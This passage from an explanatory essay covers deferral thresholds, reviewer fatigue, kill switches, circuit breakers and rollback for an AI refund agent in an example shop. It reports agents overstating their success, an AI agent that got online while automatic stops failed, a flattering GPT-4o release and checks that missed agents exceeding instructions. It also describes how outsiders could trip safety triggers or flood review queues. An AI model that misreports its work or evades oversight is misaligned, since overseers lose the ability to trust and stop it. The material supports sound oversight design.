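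A lower error rate comes at the price of fewer cases handled automatically. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate and the 300 automatic refunds fall into four groups:

| Chance that the model is right | Refunds a day | Expected errors | Loss prevented per $4 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 2 | $0.60 |
| 95% | 60 | 3 | $3 |
| 85% | 30 | 4.5 | $9 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 | $24 |

Under Chow's rule, the shop refers the bottom two groups. It spends $160 on 40 reviews and prevents 8.5 errors that would have cost $510. The agent still handles 87% of the refunds, and its errors fall from 13.5 a day to 5. Referring the 95% group too would cost $240 and prevent only $180 of losses. The first referrals are always the most productive, a pattern of diminishing returns that *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces to Chow's analysis.

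All of this assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, drop that assumption. In their *learning to defer*, the system refers a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to get that particular case right. If h is the person's chance of being right, and a review also costs staff time, the condition becomes:

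refer the case if p < h − d

For the 85% group, reviewers who are right 95% of the time prevent $6 of losses per review, which is more than the $4 a review costs. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time prevent only $3. Cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. In the 60% group, the customer's photo may be so blurred that a person also gets only 60% right, in which case review doesn't reduce losses. A referral is worth its cost when the reviewer has something the model lacks, such as permission to phone the customer or the returned kettle to inspect.

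Mozannar and Sontag also show why developers should train the model and the referral rule together. In their example, the expert judges one group of cases perfectly. A simple model trained on all the cases classifies neither group well, but one trained to leave the first group to the expert could do well on the second. A company that uses a hosted model usually can't retrain it this way, but it can still estimate h for each class of case by having a second person recheck some of its reviewers' decisions.

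### Whether the model's confidence is good enough

Chow's rule requires a value for p, and the easiest way to get one is to have the model state its confidence along with its answer. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A threshold is useful only if the model also gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones.

The best models are about as well calibrated as a person. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and guessing among four options with a stated probability of 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105.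 Five models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent, cheap model that a company might choose for customer chats, scored 0.367.

Leading models differ more when they work with documents. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six flagship models answer 41 financial questions, three times each, by searching a folder of documents. When the folder also held irrelevant files, GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for 118 of its 123 answers. Sending answers with confidence below 90 to human review would have referred five answers and caught 4 of its 26 errors. The same rule would have referred 37 of Claude Fable 5's 118 answers and caught 14 of its 23 errors. The grader marked some correct answers as wrong, so the true error counts are lower. Even so, a referral rule based on confidence would be of some use to a deployer of Claude Fable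 5 but almost none to a deployer of GPT-5.6-sol.

Agents are worse at judging whether they have finished a job. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran three models on 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked them to estimate how likely each solution was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate but achieved 35%, and Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% but achieved 22%. When comparing a successful solution with a failed one, the models gave the successful one a higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

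Asking the models to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2 Codex, it lowered every estimate by about the same amount, so a threshold separated good work from bad no better than before. These models are about a year old, but newer ones are still overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports gaps of 13 to 41 percentage points between predicted and actual success on command-line tasks, with the smallest gap for GLM-5.2.

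Rescaling a model's stated confidence can't repair a bad ranking. Shen (2026) proves this in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* for any adjustment that keeps the answers in the same order. A stated 90% may become 70%, but the same cases still come first in the review queue. Shen then tested eleven small models on two sets of questions, using 200 answered questions to find a confidence threshold that would keep errors below a chosen limit with 95% certainty. Only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified for a 20% error limit, and none for 10%. The models are old and small, but establishing a strict limit takes many checked cases for any model.

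The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers can be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states in words. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) used these probabilities in a sales assistant that decides whether to commit to a price quote. The software turns each decision into a multiple-choice question and reads the probability of each option. These probabilities differed from actual accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 12.5 points for the same model's stated confidence. The finding may not hold for every model, since *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence was better calibrated. Many hosted models also don't return their probabilities.

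The sales assistant is close to what the shop needs. Fixed pricing rules sent 42.5% of 1,512 simulated decisions to a manager, the model settled 38.0% alone, and the salesperson received the 19.5% where confidence was low. Accuracy on the automatic decisions was 89.4%, the same as for fixed rules alone. The benefit was in the 49 risky cases that no rule covered, where the system sent 34 to a person and the rules alone flagged none. The system also escalated 90 cases to the manager unnecessarily.

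The shop should set a separate threshold for each language and type of request, using its own checked cases, because a threshold that works for one kind of case can fail for another. In Shen's tests, thresholds didn't transfer from one set of questions to the other. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) found that a single threshold for all languages missed the accuracy target in the harder ones. Separate thresholds met the target in every language, but sent far more cases to human review in some languages than in others.

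Letting the agent decide when to hand a case to a human is riskier, because customers can influence that choice. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests 20 models with simulated customers. One type of customer who kept talking after a decision got a hand-off in 31.2% of conversations, compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Graders judged 152 of those 179 hand-offs wrong. A few persistent customers could fill the shop's review queue this way.

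### Four reviewers and 500 requests

The shop's 200 daily reviews take 20 hours at six minutes each. Its four reviewers have a combined 26 hours a day, which leaves time for 60 more cases. The classifier for legal threats described earlier would send them 247 conversations a day, or nearly 25 hours of work at the same pace. Adding a second classifier to remove false alarms would reduce this to 65 conversations, but those would still take 6.5 hours, slightly more than the six hours the reviewers have left.

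Once the queue is full, each new referral displaces another case. A referral then costs the value of the displaced review, which can be far more than $4. In Chow's terms, d rises, so the shop should lower the confidence threshold below which it refers cases.

If the reviewers can check 60 of the 300 automatic refunds, the shop has to choose which. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank cases by more than the chance of an error:

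value of a review = chance of error × chance that a reviewer can fix it × harm ÷ cost of the review

Reviewing a $100 refund with a 10% chance of error saves an expected $5 per minute if the reviewer can settle it for certain in two minutes. Reviewing a $60 refund with a 30% chance of error saves an expected 75 cents per minute if the review takes 12 minutes and settles the case only half the time. Ranking by risk alone would put the $60 refund first.

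Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers, half of them wrong, where reviewers had time to check only 144. Ranking by risk and ranking by value found almost the same number of wrong answers, but ranking by value found about 102 that could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 43 for ranking by risk. Ranking by value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were harder to correct. The benchmark doesn't count blocking a wrong answer as a success unless the answer is also corrected. In refund cases, blocking is often enough, so ranking by value would probably help the shop less than it did in this test.

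Now suppose the shop disables the refund tool. All 500 daily refund requests go to the reviewers and need 50 hours of work. The reviewers finish 260 a day, so the backlog grows by 240. After five days, 1,200 customers are waiting, and a new request at the back of the queue waits more than four days. When the tool comes back, the reviewers have time for only 60 old cases a day. Without extra help, they need 20 days to clear the backlog, or four days for each day the tool was off.

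The shop can respond in several ways:

- Priority decides who waits, without shortening the queue. If the reviewers do the 200 large refunds first, they have time for 60 of the 300 small ones. The other 240 customers wait, and the oldest small requests may never reach the front unless the shop reserves some time for them.
- Delay is cheap if the fault lasts a day and the shop gives customers an honest date. In a longer outage, customers write again to ask about their money, which adds work.
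- Refusal shrinks the queue at once. The shop could stop granting goodwill refunds for late parcels while the tool is off. It shouldn't refuse refunds it owes, because then it only moves its own failure onto the customers.
- Borrowed staff have to supply 24 hours a day, or about four more people at the usual pace. People new to the work might need nine minutes a case, and then the shop needs six. They also need accounts, training and authority to pay refunds, which the shop can arrange only before the fault.

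Without any of these, the reviewers will probably speed up. To finish 500 cases in 26 hours, they could spend only about three minutes on each. The statistics would no longer show a backlog, but the decisions might be much worse.

### How carefully people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, the requests for approval that appear before the agent runs a command. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

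Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check by a language model blocked 89% of the same commands.

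Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers were not risking projects of their own. People guarding their own production database might do better. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within a session, which fits what software practitioners reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under deadline pressure.

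Reviewers can lean too heavily on the model's suggestion even when they read the case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

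Other studies find a much weaker effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. That total includes assessments where the advice was right, so 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement 29 times. Time pressure didn't make the experts give up correct judgements more often, though it made the resulting estimates worse. They had recorded their own estimates before seeing the advice, which probably protected them.

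*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. The bias was strongest among paid online participants with no stake in the task, and much weaker among experts doing something like their real work. The shop's reviewers are more like the experts, but the mammogram results are a reason not to count on them being less biased, particularly if the agent has been right for months.

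When a person takes over a whole case partway through, it can take longer and leave the customer less satisfied. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied a field experiment from August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. A language-model agent handled some standard chats while a worker supervised, and a person had to take over in 65% of them. When software escalated a chat because the problem was beyond the agent, the chat took 19.1% longer than a comparable one that a person handled throughout, but customers were as satisfied and came back no more often. When software escalated because the customer was already frustrated, the chat took 40.8% longer, and ratings fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale.

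In the frustrated cases, the workers also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think late hand-offs left the workers little hope of rescuing the conversation. When workers stepped in on their own initiative, usually earlier, ratings fell by only 0.52 points. The comparison relies on matched chats, so some of the difference may come from the customers. The results support routing the shop's angry customers early and allowing more than six minutes for chats the agent has already handled badly.

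### What reviewers need to see

Permission prompts often show a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

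If the shop shows its reviewers only an order number, an amount and an "approve" button, they may think a $60 refund is harmless because they can't see that it's the customer's fourth this month, or that the agent has refunded eight orders in the same conversation. The screen should show the payment's effect, the account's recent refunds, the customer's own words and photo, and the policy rule that applies. If a reviewer takes over a case midway, the screen should also show what the agent has already done and promised. Microsoft's design guidance on falling back to people lists common pitfalls that include unclear or late hand-off signals and users not knowing what to do after they take over.

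These facts should come from the shop's records, not the agent's summary. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its automated check evaluates a command, so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision. The check performed worse when its input included those messages and tool results. Human reviewers may be persuaded in the same way, since a faulty agent writes its justification as fluently as a sound one.

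According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a model's explanations can increase over-reliance on its advice, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "The courier lost the parcel" is therefore risky unless the reviewer can check it against the courier's record. The same summary reports that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. The shop could hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has chosen, at least for expensive refunds, but this would use more of the same 26 hours.

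### The objection that review becomes a formality

Critics argue that a company can keep a person in the process without keeping real control. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) holds that human oversight means little unless the person can independently see what the agent is doing. More review can also make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second leads to a worse outcome because the reviewer tires.

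That conclusion comes from a model of fatigue that was not tested on people, but simple arithmetic shows how it could hold. Suppose the 200 riskiest cases contain 20 errors and the other 300 contain 5. If reviewers see only the 200 riskiest cases in a day and catch 90% of the errors, they catch 18. If they review all 500 and catch only 40%, they catch 10.

One response is to ask people to review fewer, better-chosen cases. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing, which runs commands in an isolated environment where they can do little harm, cut permission prompts by 84%. This is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Similarly, the shop's hourly cap lets small refunds go unreviewed with a known maximum loss.

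People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans.

A company can also have a second model handle routine approvals, as Anthropic has done. Anthropic's check returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, so this check needs standing limits too. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

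The second reply is to measure the reviewers with planted test cases. The shop could add four false claims a day to the 200 real ones, which would take 24 more minutes of review each day. After 25 days it would have 100 results. If reviewers caught 85, their true catch rate would probably be between about 78% and 92%. The gateway has to recognise the tests and pay nothing when a reviewer approves one. The tests must also resemble the agent's real mistakes, because an obvious error, such as a refund for a $9,000 kettle, would show only whether reviewers are looking at the claims at all.

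Planted cases also help interpret the *override rate*, the share of the agent's recommendations that reviewers change. By itself, an override rate of 2% could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers are inattentive. If the same reviewers catch half of the planted errors, and their overrides are mostly correct, the agent is probably wrong in about 4% of cases and reviewers miss half of its errors. The shop can also assign cases to reviewers at random and compare their override rates. If one reviewer overrides 1% and another 8%, at least one of them is judging badly.

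A low override rate is a weak reason to give the agent more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may come from habit or fatigue, which matters for tools that widen an agent's permissions based on past approvals. The shop should raise its $100 limit only if reviewers who pass the planted tests rarely find anything to change. It should not set a target for overrides, since reviewers could meet it by refusing good refunds.

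## Deciding when to disable, and how fast

The bad prompt edit cost the online shop $144,000 because the shop took 40 minutes to stop the refunds. That time to stop has four parts. Someone has to detect the fault, someone has to decide to disable the refund tool, the change has to reach the gateway, and the payment service has to finish the calls it has already accepted. With no cap in force, the time might divide like this:

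| Part | What happens | Time | Loss at $3,600 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | An accountant notices the payment account emptying | 25 minutes | $90,000 |
| Decision | Staff find the person who may disable refunds, and that person agrees | 12 minutes | $43,200 |
| Spread of the change | The new rule reaches the gateway | 3 minutes | $10,800 |
| Unfinished calls | The payment service completes refunds it has accepted | 2 seconds | $120 |

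A faster gateway could save this shop at most $10,800, while detecting the fault in one minute would save $86,400.

Preparing and rolling out an off switch can take longer than finding the fault, as it did in Google Cloud's worldwide outage on 12 June 2025. According to Google's incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The faulty code had an off switch, which Google calls a "red-button", but it wasn't ready to roll out until about minute 25, and the rollout took until minute 40. The bad data that triggered the crash had spread around the world within seconds. A company that can push a new prompt to every conversation at once needs an equally fast way to withdraw a tool.

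The outage also disabled Google's status page and the monitoring that some customers ran on Google's cloud. The shop's alerts should therefore run on a different platform from the agent.

Published stopping times often cover only part of the interval between the start of a problem and the shutdown. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's research workloads stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time needed to notice a problem and give the order.

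### Circuit breakers

When a failure is obvious, software can detect it and decide what to do without waiting for a person. The usual device is a *circuit breaker*, a piece of software that sits in front of a service and stops calling it after repeated failures. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the idea. The breaker has three states, named after electrical circuits:

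- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts the failures.
- Open: every call returns an error at once, without reaching the service.
- Half-open: after a wait, the breaker lets a trial call through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the wait starts again.

Fowler's sample code opens the circuit breaker after five failures and resets the count whenever a call succeeds. A breaker can also open when half of all calls fail, or use different thresholds for different errors, such as 10 timeouts but only 3 failed connections. In Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the breaker counts failures within a fixed interval, so occasional errors don't add up over weeks, and it closes only after several trial calls in a row succeed. Fowler also recommends that operations staff be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand.

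A breaker helps the shop when the payment service goes down. After five failed refunds, the agent stops trying, and customers get an immediate answer instead of waiting for each call to time out.

Brooker (2022), an engineer at AWS, objects in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. In his example, a database keeps customers whose names start with A to H on one server and the rest on others. If the first server is overloaded, opening the breaker also cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose servers work, while leaving it closed does nothing about the overload.

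The shop would face this problem if a single bank, used by a tenth of its customers, began rejecting refunds. A separate breaker for each bank would let refunds continue for the other customers, but it would react slowly. The agent issues about 12.5 refunds an hour, so five failures at that bank would take roughly four hours. With a lower threshold, the breaker would react sooner but open by mistake more often.

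Work can also pile up while a breaker is open. OpenAI (2026) traces an outage on 4 March 2026 to a breaker that had paused part of its scheduling system. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information, and they all ran at once when the breaker closed. Error rates stayed high for about 30 minutes. If the shop saves refund requests while a breaker is open, it should release them gradually.

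### Wrong answers that look like successes

A breaker that counts errors would not have stopped the bad prompt edit, because the faulty refunds all returned success codes. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* calls such failures implicit errors and says that only end-to-end system tests can detect wrong content.

In Fowler's simple breaker, every success also resets the failure count, so the fault makes the breaker less likely to open. Even if the payment service timed out on every third refund, the count would never exceed one.

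*Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells an account of a research system in which two of four agents passed messages back and forth in a loop for eleven days. Every health check passed, and the owner discovered the loop from a $47,000 bill. The account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The bill averages about $4,300 a day, so an alert on daily spending would probably have exposed the loop on the first or second day.

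The shop can build the kind of test Google describes by creating a test customer with eight past orders. Every five minutes, a program messages the agent as this customer to request a refund on one order. It then checks the payment records for exactly one refund, using a test account so that no money moves. After the bad prompt edit, the agent would refund all eight orders, and the test would fail within five minutes. The test catches only the faults that its script triggers, so it would miss a prompt that mishandles late wedding gifts.

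### Signals from the shop's own records

The total value of refunds in the last hour is the best signal for a large fault. It is normally about $750, and the bad prompt would push it past $1,500 within 15 seconds. An alert at $1,500 would nearly eliminate the 25-minute detection delay and cut the loss from $144,000 to about $55,000. Google generally avoids monitoring systems that try to learn their own thresholds, but it makes an exception for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in the number of user requests, because these rules catch severe problems very quickly.

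Refund value is much less useful for a small fault. Suppose a prompt change causes 30 extra wrong refunds a day. The shop's daily count already varies by about 17 through chance alone, so the increase could go unnoticed for several days. *Sampled grading*, in which a person or a second model later checks refunds at random, works better. If the shop grades 15 refunds a day, the sample will include at least one of the extra errors on about three days out of four.

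Complaints reveal refunds that the agent wrongly refused, but they are nearly useless for detecting the bad prompt edit because few customers complain about receiving too much money. Reversals (refunds that staff later cancel or correct) are more reliable because each one is a confirmed mistake, but they arrive hours or days late.

The shop should also watch how many cases reach its staff, who are the agent's fallback. A sudden rise may mean that the gateway is refusing more calls or that the agent is abandoning more cases. A sudden fall can be just as serious. If hand-offs drop to zero after a prompt edit, the edit probably removed the instruction to hand cases over.

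The shop can use changes in customers' mood to help choose which conversations to grade. OpenAI found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain problems. Grading these first would find more errors for the same effort, but it would miss eight undeserved refunds that left customers happy, so part of the sample should stay random.

More signals also produce more false alarms. Google's engineers report that people who receive too many urgent alerts start to skim or ignore them, and that a person can respond with real urgency only a few times a day. The team behind Google's Bigtable database once received so many alerts that it often missed problems that affected users. The shop should reserve urgent alerts for signals that might justify disabling a tool, and put the rest in a daily report.

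### How likely a fault has to be

An alert rarely proves that something is wrong, so the operator has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, L the loss it would cause in the next hour, and C the cost of having the refund tool off for that hour. If the operator leaves the tool on, the expected loss is p × L. If the operator disables it, the shop pays C whether or not the fault is real. The operator should therefore disable the tool when:

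p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

The agent handles about 12.5 refunds an hour. If having a person handle each one instead costs $4 in staff time and $8 in delay and lost goodwill, C is $150 an hour. With the $3,000 hourly cap, the threshold is 150 ÷ 3,000, or 5%. Without the cap, the faulty agent loses $216,000 an hour, and the threshold falls to about 0.07%.

The shop can estimate p from its past alerts. Suppose it has two serious faults a year, and each of the alerts below fires during both:

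| Alert | False alarms a year | Chance the fault is real | With the cap | Without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $1,500 in an hour | 12 | 14% | Disable | Disable |
| A wrong refund in the daily sample | 50 | 4% | Investigate first | Disable |
| A sharp fall in hand-offs to staff | 100 | 2% | Investigate first | Disable |
| A customer's second refund request in a week | 5,000 | 0.04% | Investigate first | Investigate first |

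Without a cap, the shop should disable refunds even for an alert that is wrong 98% of the time. It would disable them about 160 times a year and be right to do so twice. The cap removes most of that disruption. At a 2% chance of a fault, leaving the tool on for an hour has an expected cost of $60 with the cap and $4,320 without it, so standing limits give the operator time to investigate.

A rolling cap gives the operator even more time than these averages suggest. Once the faulty agent has used up the hour's allowance, an operator who gets the alert immediately has most of an hour before the next $3,000 is at risk. Honest customers have to wait too, so the operator still has a reason to hurry.

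Under the rule, it is sometimes better to leave a faulty tool on. The 30 extra wrong refunds a day cost the shop $75 an hour, half the cost of disabling the tool. Even if the operator is certain of the fault, the shop is better off correcting the prompt while refunds continue, or sending only the affected kind of case to staff.

### What the rule assumes

The rule compares average costs, which suits a shop that can absorb an occasional large loss. A company that would go bankrupt from a $216,000 loss should disable the tool at a lower probability. The rule also treats all harm as money. If the agent might be leaking customers' phone numbers, nobody can estimate L reliably, and the operator should disable the tool on slight evidence.

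L should include only the losses that disabling the tool would prevent, not money the shop has already lost. If the agent could make half of the same refunds through a browser, disabling the refund tool would prevent only half the loss, and the threshold with the cap would double to 10%.

C also changes, because each extra hour costs more once the reviewers fall behind. The operator should recalculate as C rises and as the investigation changes p. An operator who disabled refunds at a 14% chance of a fault and has since ruled out most causes may have good reason to restore them, if the conditions for a safe return to service are met.

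The estimate of p is the least certain input, because two faults a year are too few to measure a rate. The uncertainty matters less when p is far from the threshold. If the shop really has one serious fault a year instead of two, the 14% in the first row falls to about 8%, which is still above 5%. If it has four, the 4% in the second row rises to about 7%, and the operator should disable the tool instead of investigating first.

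### Automatic and human triggers

Software can apply the rule in seconds, while the shop's staff took 12 minutes to decide. Without a cap, those 12 minutes cost $43,200. If a false trip keeps refunds off for an hour and costs $150, an automatic trigger is worth having with up to 288 false trips for each real fault. With the rolling cap, the agent has already spent its allowance, so the 12 minutes cost very little and a person can make the decision. No trigger is fast enough to stop a fault that does its damage in a single call, like the PocketOS deletion.

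People who are unsure tend to delay a decision while they wait for more information. One remedy is a deadline after which the tool shuts off by default. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out such a rule for the company's internal research systems from August 2026. Responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

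Under such a rule, the responder needs evidence to keep the system running, not to stop it. Whether 30 minutes is short enough depends on the standing limits. A fault at the shop could cost $108,000 in that time without a cap, but at most $3,000 with the rolling cap. Without a cap, a deadline of a minute or two would make more sense, and software would have to disable the system to meet it.

Automatic triggers can fail too. Stan (2026) reports a September 2026 case in an internal research system in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. An alert fired after about 12 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

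With the same timings and no cap, the shop's bad prompt would cost about $583,000. Fast detection saves little if nobody checks that the stop worked. After any automatic stop, the shop's software should check the payment service's records to see whether refunds have ended. If they haven't, it should alert someone with the authority and access to end them, though an acknowledgment shows only that someone has seen the alert.

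An off switch's implementation can determine whether the agent stops or keeps running when the switch fails. Hemingway's first example stores the switch outside the agent so that the agent can't turn itself back on. The post recommends controls that fail closed, but its sample code lets the agent keep running if the setting is missing, for example because someone deleted or misspelled it.

Some model providers now offer automatic stops. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation that looks wrong. The review runs alongside the agent instead of before each action, so a harmful action may already be complete, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. An alert that the system registered a block doesn't confirm that the agent stopped. The customer's software still has to stop sending the agent's actions to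 its tools.

Coverage also depends on how the customer's software connects to the model. For some requests, OpenAI sends an alert but doesn't stop the conversation, and the system doesn't cover the Chat Completions interface at all. The system can flag legitimate activity and end a customer's chat, and OpenAI offers no general way to resume it.

This would be a useful addition to the shop's own triggers but a poor replacement for them, because the provider's system stops one conversation at a time, while the bad prompt edit affects about seven new ones every minute. To stop the fault across all conversations, the shop needs a trigger that monitors total refunds and disables the tool for everyone.

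### Outsiders who trip the switch on purpose

An automatic trigger also gives outsiders a way to turn a service off. Developers of cryptocurrency software have faced this problem. The Block's *Ethereum community members propose new standard to mitigate DeFi hacks* describes a proposed circuit breaker that limits how fast money can leave a financial program, so that a thief can't empty it in seconds. Like the shop's alert on refund value, it responds to the flow of money, not errors.

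In an audit of a breaker of this kind, Zellic's *CircuitBreaker complexity introduces unnecessary attack surfaces* warns that anyone with enough capital can trip it by moving large sums, which locks up other users' money. An administrator then has to step in. Lifting the limit releases everyone's funds at the same time, including those of the person who tripped the breaker.

Tripping the shop's trigger would take far less capital. In an ordinary hour, eight extra refunds of $100 would bring the total above $1,500, and an attacker could get them by buying eight items and cancelling the orders. A prankster might do this to annoy customers, while a fraudster might do it to push false claims into a crowded review queue, where tired staff are more likely to approve them.

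Repeated attacks also make the alert less informative. If outsiders trip it 100 times a year, on top of the 12 ordinary false alarms, the chance that any one alert is a real fault falls from 14% to about 2%. That is below the 5% threshold that applies with the cap in force, so the operator should stop disabling refunds automatically in response to this alert.

The shop can make the trigger harder to abuse by counting only the first refund from each account and ignoring accounts less than a month old. The attacker would then need eight established accounts. The bad prompt edit would still trip the alert in about two minutes, because it affects seven customers a minute and most of them have older accounts. The hourly cap should keep counting every refund, because each one costs the shop money regardless of who receives it.

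## Fallbacks and the return to service

While the refund tool is off, about 300 customers a day still ask for refunds that the agent would normally pay. The online shop needs another way to serve them, and eventually a safe way to switch the tool back on.

Jacob Gabrielson, a senior principal engineer at AWS, distinguishes a retry, a failover and a fallback in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* adds the rollback, a return to an earlier state known to be good. At the shop they would look like this:

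- Retry: the gateway sends a refund call again after it times out.
- Failover: the gateway sends the call to a second, identical payment server because the first is down.
- Fallback: a different mechanism does the work. A web form saves the request, and a member of staff pays it.
- Rollback: the shop restores last week's prompt.

Retries and failover don't help with the bad prompt edit, because every attempt and every copy of the agent uses the same prompt. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends substitute models for when the main one is unavailable, but a substitute might not help here, because it would receive the same faulty instructions. The shop needs a fallback to serve customers while the tool is off, and a rollback to remove the fault.

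### Why a rollback may not restore the old behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends on its code, model, prompt, retrieved documents and any notes it keeps on earlier conversations. Suppose a colleague rewrote the returns policy on the day of the bad prompt edit. If the shop restores only the prompt, the old prompt runs with the new policy, a combination nobody has tested.

A company can also restore some parts much faster than others. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly. They began restoring the previous model on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. An emergency prompt may not suit the old model, so a company should record the edit and decide whether to remove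 it once the old model is back.

When two faults overlap, fixing one may seem to have no effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and reversed that on 7 April. A change on 26 March introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April, so a user affected by both changes would have had three more days of trouble after the first reversal. On 16 April, Anthropic added a prompt instruction to keep replies short, which it removed four days later when wider tests showed a 3% drop in quality. Each change reached different users at different times, and Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first.

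A rollback can fail when the old version of a program can't read data saved by the new one. In an example from AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the new version compresses the data it saves, and the old version can't read the compressed format. AWS splits such a change into two releases. The first lets every server read both formats, but the servers keep writing the old one. The second, usually a few days later, starts writing the new format. AWS can then safely roll back the second release, but not both, because the original version still can't read the new format.

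An agent's memory causes the opposite problem, because the old version can read it. If the faulty agent wrote "entitled to refunds on all orders" in customers' notes, the restored agent might act on them. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoMem* that rewinding a session in Google's agent toolkit doesn't restore data stored for the user or the whole application. Their system saves a snapshot of the entire memory at every write. In their tests, restoring a snapshot made agents' answers match the earlier state better than relying on a prompt did. Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo outside effects, so the shop would still have to recover any refunded money separately.

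The shop can prepare by recording the model version, prompt, tools, permissions and policy documents of each release as one set. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar baseline that covers prompts, tools and permissions. If the provider has retired the old model, the shop can't restore the whole set and should test the partly restored set as a new version.

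### Gabrielson's case against fallbacks

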